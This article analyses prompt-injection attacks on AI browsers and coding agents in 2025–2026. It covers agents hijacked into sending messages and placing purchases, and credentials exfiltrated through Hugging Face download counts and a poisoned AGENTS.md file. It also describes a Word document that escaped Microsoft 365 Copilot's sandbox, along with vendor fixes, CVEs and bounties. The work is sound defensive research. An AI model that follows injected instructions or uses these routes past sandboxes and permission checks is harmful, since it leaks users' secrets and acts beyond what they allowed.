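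The claim is also too broad when applied to the whole browser rather than just the model. Atlas's rule that it must ask the user before sending a message was only an instruction to the model, and the hijacked agent sent the messages anyway. But the block on clicking the final purchase button was written in code, and Zenity tried for a couple of days without ever getting past it.

The tablet order went through because Atlas asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place it. OpenAI had blocked a purchase button but not this other way to buy. OpenAI could extend the block to shopping assistants, but it would have to know about all of them. Amazon is better placed to ask the customer to confirm when an agent orders to a new address, provided it can tell that an agent is placing the order. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of deployed agents, records that Amazon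 threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

Google has described a broader limit in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). Chrome is meant to restrict an agent to websites relevant to the user's task. A component that has no access to the content of web pages decides which sites are relevant, and the agent can't add others without that component's approval, so a request to sign up for a newsletter shouldn't give the agent access to WhatsApp. Google also uses ordinary code to require confirmation before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as those of banks.

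These limits have gaps. The model that judges whether a new site is relevant can be wrong, especially for a task like planning a holiday, which may involve a dozen sites. Restricting sites also doesn't prevent harm within a site the user asked for, such as an agent deleting messages when asked to summarise the inbox. Google started with a simpler version that doesn't separate the sites an agent may only read from those where it may also act. Zenity's summary doesn't explain how the site restrictions fared in its attacks on Gemini. But Google offers up to $20,000 to anyone who demonstrates a serious breach of these boundaries, so it evidently thinks they still have bugs to fix.

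Academic researchers disagree about how much a stricter boundary would limit AI browsers. The University of Washington team saw no clear way to solve the problem while keeping the browsers' capabilities, and the safest browser it tested, Firefox's AI Mode, was also the most limited. Two months later, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) were more hopeful in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. They found that existing AI browsers often violated the policy even when not under attack. They then built a mechanism to enforce it in BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, and reported that the agent stayed useful and ran only slightly slower. The result is encouraging, but the five companies' products differ from BrowserOS, and people may give them more demanding tasks than a benchmark includes.

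Hard limits also have bugs, as Perplexity's file block showed. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported another example in November. Lockdown Mode puts extra restrictions on ChatGPT, but a flaw in how ChatGPT previewed web pages let an attacker get round them and steal chats. OpenAI has patched the flaw. Zenity treats the failure of Perplexity's block as further evidence that attackers will nearly always find another route, and it may be right while agents have so many powers. Still, moving a safeguard out of the model and into code at least leaves a company with bugs it knows how to fix, since both of these were ordinary coding mistakes that engineers can find, correct and test.

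### Why a low hijack rate is not a fix

Companies that rely on the model to resist attacks can measure its resistance by the share of test attacks that succeed. Google uses this rate to judge changes to its browser agent, but Parker's account gives no figure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no published safety evaluation for Comet.

If a company reduced the success rate of attacks to 0.5%, or one attempt in 200, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). To keep that chance below 5%, the company would need a rate of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. An attack like the one on Atlas could involve far more than 200 attempts, because everyone who uses an agent on that thread on X supplies another one with no extra effort by the attacker. With 10,000 attempts at 0.5%, the attacker could expect about 50 hijacked accounts.

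Real attempts aren't independent, which could help either attackers or defenders. If a model resists a malicious web page once, it will probably resist the same page again, so 200 copies of a weak attack may all fail. But an average success rate of 0.5% could mean that one test attack in 200 works every time and the others never do. An attacker who finds the one that works can rely on it, and attackers can keep revising their attempts in private, as Zenity did. OpenAI tries to find such attacks first with a model trained to act as the attacker. In the December 2025 blog post that Nolan quoted, the company wrote that this model had found attack strategies that its human testers had missed.

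The rate also doesn't measure how much damage each successful attack does. OpenAI gave Atlas a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts. An attacker could hijack the agent just as often in that mode, but the agent couldn't message the user's WhatsApp contacts or shop with their Amazon account.

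## Coding agents and the Copilot sandbox, 2026

Logging an agent out of its accounts is less practical when its job is to maintain a software project. On GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, anyone with an account can open an issue in a public project to report a bug or suggest a feature. Some projects have an AI agent sort incoming issues without human supervision. At Black Hat in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security showed that a single issue could hijack three such agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex.

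Meged attacked each agent on its default settings in its maker's own repository, the place on GitHub where a project's code is stored. Witts (2026) noted in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the companies therefore couldn't blame a customer for setting the agent up badly.

### From a public issue to the project's credentials

A new issue can set off a workflow, a list of steps that GitHub runs automatically on a temporary computer called a runner. GMO Flatt Security published one such workflow from the Claude Code repository. The workflow put information from each issue into Claude's prompt and gave the agent a GitHub token, which works like a password for the repository. The agent also needs a key to use Anthropic's models, so a stranger's text and the project's credentials end up on the same machine. This resembles Dana's situation, except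 that nobody has to ask for a summary.

Microsoft (2026) had warned in June that Anthropic's GitHub tool could expose a workflow's secrets in this way. If attackers steal a token that lets them change the code, the damage can also spread beyond the project to anyone who later installs the altered software. Underhill (2026) writes in *Black Hat 2026* that Meged's attack on Gemini CLI could have led to this.

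Novee mainly blamed the harness, the ordinary software around the model that decides which tools the agent can use and which commands need approval. In all three products, one part of the harness marked something as safe, and a later part gave it more power than that check had accounted for. Novee found a similar problem in the code editor Cursor, where asking the agent to explain a malicious public project could run an attacker's commands. Novee's Assaf Levkovich told The Hacker News (2026) that the cause was a feature of Git, the standard program for tracking code changes, that became exploitable once an agent ran Git commands by itself.

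A harness that is safe only when the model resists prompt injection is badly designed, and engineers can correct it, which they can't do with the model. One could still fault the model, since each attack starts with it following a stranger's instructions, but developers already know that models do this. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, and attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

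### Three companies' repairs

Anthropic needed several patches because Meged kept finding new ways to bypass its protections. Claude Code ran 23 checks for dangerous commands, but one command passed them and ran the attacker's code on the runner. Anthropic responded by removing the agent's access to the command line. Meged then stole secrets with commands that Claude Code approved automatically because they only read data. The last attack sent data out through Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing site that Claude Code could visit without asking for permission. An attacker could encode the stolen data in the site's public download counts.

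According to MITRE's record of this last flaw, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code version 2.1.163. The record existed by 23 June, six weeks before the talk. In an advisory that the security company Corgea reproduces, Anthropic told customers who update by hand to install the new version. Those with automatic updates already had it.

Intruder, a security company that tracks CVEs, lists two scores for the flaw, 6.0 and 9.1, from different versions of CVSS. Both are based on the attacker being able to read a lot of data, but the higher score is also based on the attacker being able to alter it. The lower score seems more accurate, because an attacker can use download counts to leak secrets but not to change a file.

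Anthropic had closed Zenity's reports on Claude in Chrome without a fix, but it persisted in this case, most likely because each of Meged's attacks exposed a particular rule in the code that engineers could change.

Google announced its fix in April, more than three months before the talk. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. An outsider could put malicious settings in a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and the runner would carry out the attacker's commands before the agent's sandbox started. In the mode that approves every action automatically, Gemini CLI also ignored the user's list of permitted tools. Google scored the flaw 10.0, the maximum. Witts connects that score with another part of Meged's attack, in which a command reached secrets that Google had tried to keep from it. But the passages of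 Google's advisory that The Hacker News quotes are about trusted folders and permitted tools.

Gemini CLI now loads a folder's settings only if the user has explicitly trusted the folder, and it enforces the list of permitted tools. Google knew that the change would break some customers' workflows and warned that they might "fail silently". Google's GitHub workflow normally fetches the newest version of Gemini CLI, but customers who had fixed theirs at an older version had to upgrade. Everyone running the tool unattended had to decide whether outsiders could influence its input and, if so, restrict what the agent could do before marking the folder as trusted. Customers who marked it as trusted without taking these steps could bring back much of the old risk.

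According to SC Media, OpenAI's problem was in a workflow that looked for duplicate issues and ran Codex twice in the same folder. A malicious issue could make the first run add instructions to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for Codex. The second run, which had more privileges, would then follow the added instructions. OpenAI split the two runs into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted input.

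Splitting the workflow protected OpenAI's repository, but customers with a similar workflow have to split their own. OpenAI can't rewrite its customers' workflows, so it had to leave some of this work to them. It could have made Codex ignore an instruction file that an earlier run had changed, though that would have caused trouble for customers who use the file to pass instructions between runs.

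All three companies have patched the flaws that Meged reported. Neither Witts nor Underhill lists any bounties or the dates of the reports, so it is hard to compare how quickly the companies acted. Meged advised customers to "read the defaults, not the documentation". The advice is sound but hard to follow, because some of these defaults were several steps inside the harness.

### A Word document that escaped Copilot's sandbox

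Microsoft 365 Copilot writes and runs small programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection, so even a hijacked program should be unable to send data out. Bargury had called for hard limits of this kind. In the same week as Meged's talk, Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data security company, showed how a Word document could be used to bypass this one.

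Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Copilot to fill it in. Copilot runs the attacker's code, which takes control of the sandbox and then of the server underneath it in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The code escapes the sandbox through a service on that server that carried out requests without checking who sent them.

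The server, unlike the sandbox, could reach the internet. The attacker could therefore type prompts into the victim's Copilot, read the answers and decide what to ask next, using the victim's access to mail, files and chats. The attacker could continue until the conversation reached its turn limit.

The victim uploads the attacker's file in this version of the attack, so it isn't zero-click, but Lahav argues that an email or any other route for prompt injection could start it. Azure's separation between customers held, and Lahav could not reach anyone else's programs from the server. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Lahav recorded the published demonstration, so the recording simulates the connection to the attacker. That is a small gap in the evidence, because Microsoft accepted the report and paid well for it.

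Rubrik Zero Labs reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the one that gave control of the sandbox on 19 March, after 37 days, and the one that allowed escape to the server in mid-April, after about nine weeks. Other accounts give different dates. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Villamil, 2026) reports that Rubrik's Joe Hladik spoke of a patch by mid-March, while The Information's *New Microsoft Copilot Security Flaws Show How AI Can Leak Customer Secrets* dates Rubrik's report to April. Rubrik's timeline is more detailed, and the 19 March fix would explain the mid-March date.

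STAR Labs' *Microsoft Azure Kubernetes Service* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the escape Critical on its own scale but thought attackers unlikely to exploit it. The escape's CVSS score was 8.8, which counts only as High. Lahav's team received $48,000. The standing Copilot bounty pays at most $30,000, and its maximum for prompt injection is a sixth of what the team received, so Microsoft presumably paid them under its Azure rules.

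Rubrik counts five flaws, including missing authentication and a failure to check file paths. None of them is prompt injection, although the attack depended on it. Microsoft's fixes closed this way out of the sandbox, but Rubrik's timeline lists no change to make Copilot better at resisting the hidden instructions. Securing the sandbox still seems the right priority, because a hijacked Copilot that can't reach the internet from it is much less useful to an attacker.

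Microsoft's public reply was vague. A spokesperson told The Information that the company works with customers and researchers to strengthen protections. Hladik said the attack wouldn't have looked suspicious in Copilot's logs. The spokesperson answered that customers can see Copilot's activity through Microsoft's Purview software, but did not immediately say whether this includes activity in the sandbox. Rubrik launched tools for supervising AI agents that same week, so it benefits from worry about gaps in the logs, but Microsoft could have answered the sandbox question with a yes or no.

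Other attacks in 2026 began with a link, which requires less of the victim than uploading a document. OpenAI fixed one of these, AgentForger, in ChatGPT. According to The Next Web, the security company Varonis found another, SearchLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could expose emails, calendar entries and files.

### Bounties without public notice

Earlier in 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan had published attacks on three agents that work inside GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Copilot Agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Guan, who worked with two Johns Hopkins University researchers, called the method "Comment and Control", according to SecurityWeek. Text in an issue, comment or pull request title made the agents reveal keys and tokens, sometimes by posting them publicly. All three companies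 paid bounties, but The Next Web found that none had issued a CVE or a public advisory. BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the dates and amounts.

| Agent | Reported | Bounty paid | Days | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 39 | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 83 | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 24 | $500 |

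Anthropic paid $100 for its flaw, which it rated 9.4 out of 10, higher than the Copilot escape that earned $48,000. BestHub lists a fix on the day of the payment, but The Next Web mentions only a change to the documentation. Daily AI Bites quotes the new text, which warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. If Anthropic changed only the documentation, it warned users without fixing the flaw. That would also explain the amount, since Anthropic's later policy pays $100 for some reports that lead only to a documentation change.

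The companies have said little about why they gave no public notice, and none of them answered questions from The Register. GitHub at first told Guan that the problem was a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", although a company that knows about a flaw should be able to reproduce it. The Next Web suggests that companies lack an established framework for disclosing flaws that come partly from a model's behaviour, but the same companies have disclosed such flaws elsewhere. Microsoft issued a CVE for SearchLeak, and Anthropic's CVE-2026-54316 is for a flaw that an attacker can exploit only by getting untrusted text into the model's input.

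Guan's main complaint, made to The Register, was that without an advisory, customers who stay on an old version "may never know they are vulnerable". A CVE lets scanning software find the old copies, including those inside other products. For example, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* shows that its OpenShift Dev Spaces contained Claude Code 2.1.138, which is older than the fixed version. Red Hat deferred its own fix, but its customers can see the problem and decide whether to keep using that component.

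A CVE is less useful when the danger lies in a customer's settings. Gemini CLI's flaw received a CVE only after Google announced the fix. A scanner that uses the CVE can find an outdated copy, but it may pass an updated one whose owner has marked an unsafe folder as trusted. The Codex problem is even harder to track by version number, because customers may have written the risky workflow themselves. They need an advisory that describes the unsafe setup clearly enough for them to recognise it.

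Microsoft issues CVEs for some flaws in its hosted services, even though customers have nothing to install. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) labels one in Microsoft 365 Copilot "Exclusively Hosted Service" and gives no version number to check. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported another in August 2026, which Microsoft had patched on its own servers. Such a notice can still prompt customers to look for signs of past theft if the logs recorded the relevant activity and Microsoft says when the service was exposed.

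Rubrik's flaw affected both Copilot and Azure Kubernetes Service, which companies use to run their own programs on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* says customers must act to resolve it. This presumably means the companies using the Kubernetes service, since Microsoft runs Copilot's servers itself. But the title names only the Kubernetes service, so an administrator watching for Copilot notices could easily have missed that a Word document was enough to take over the assistant.
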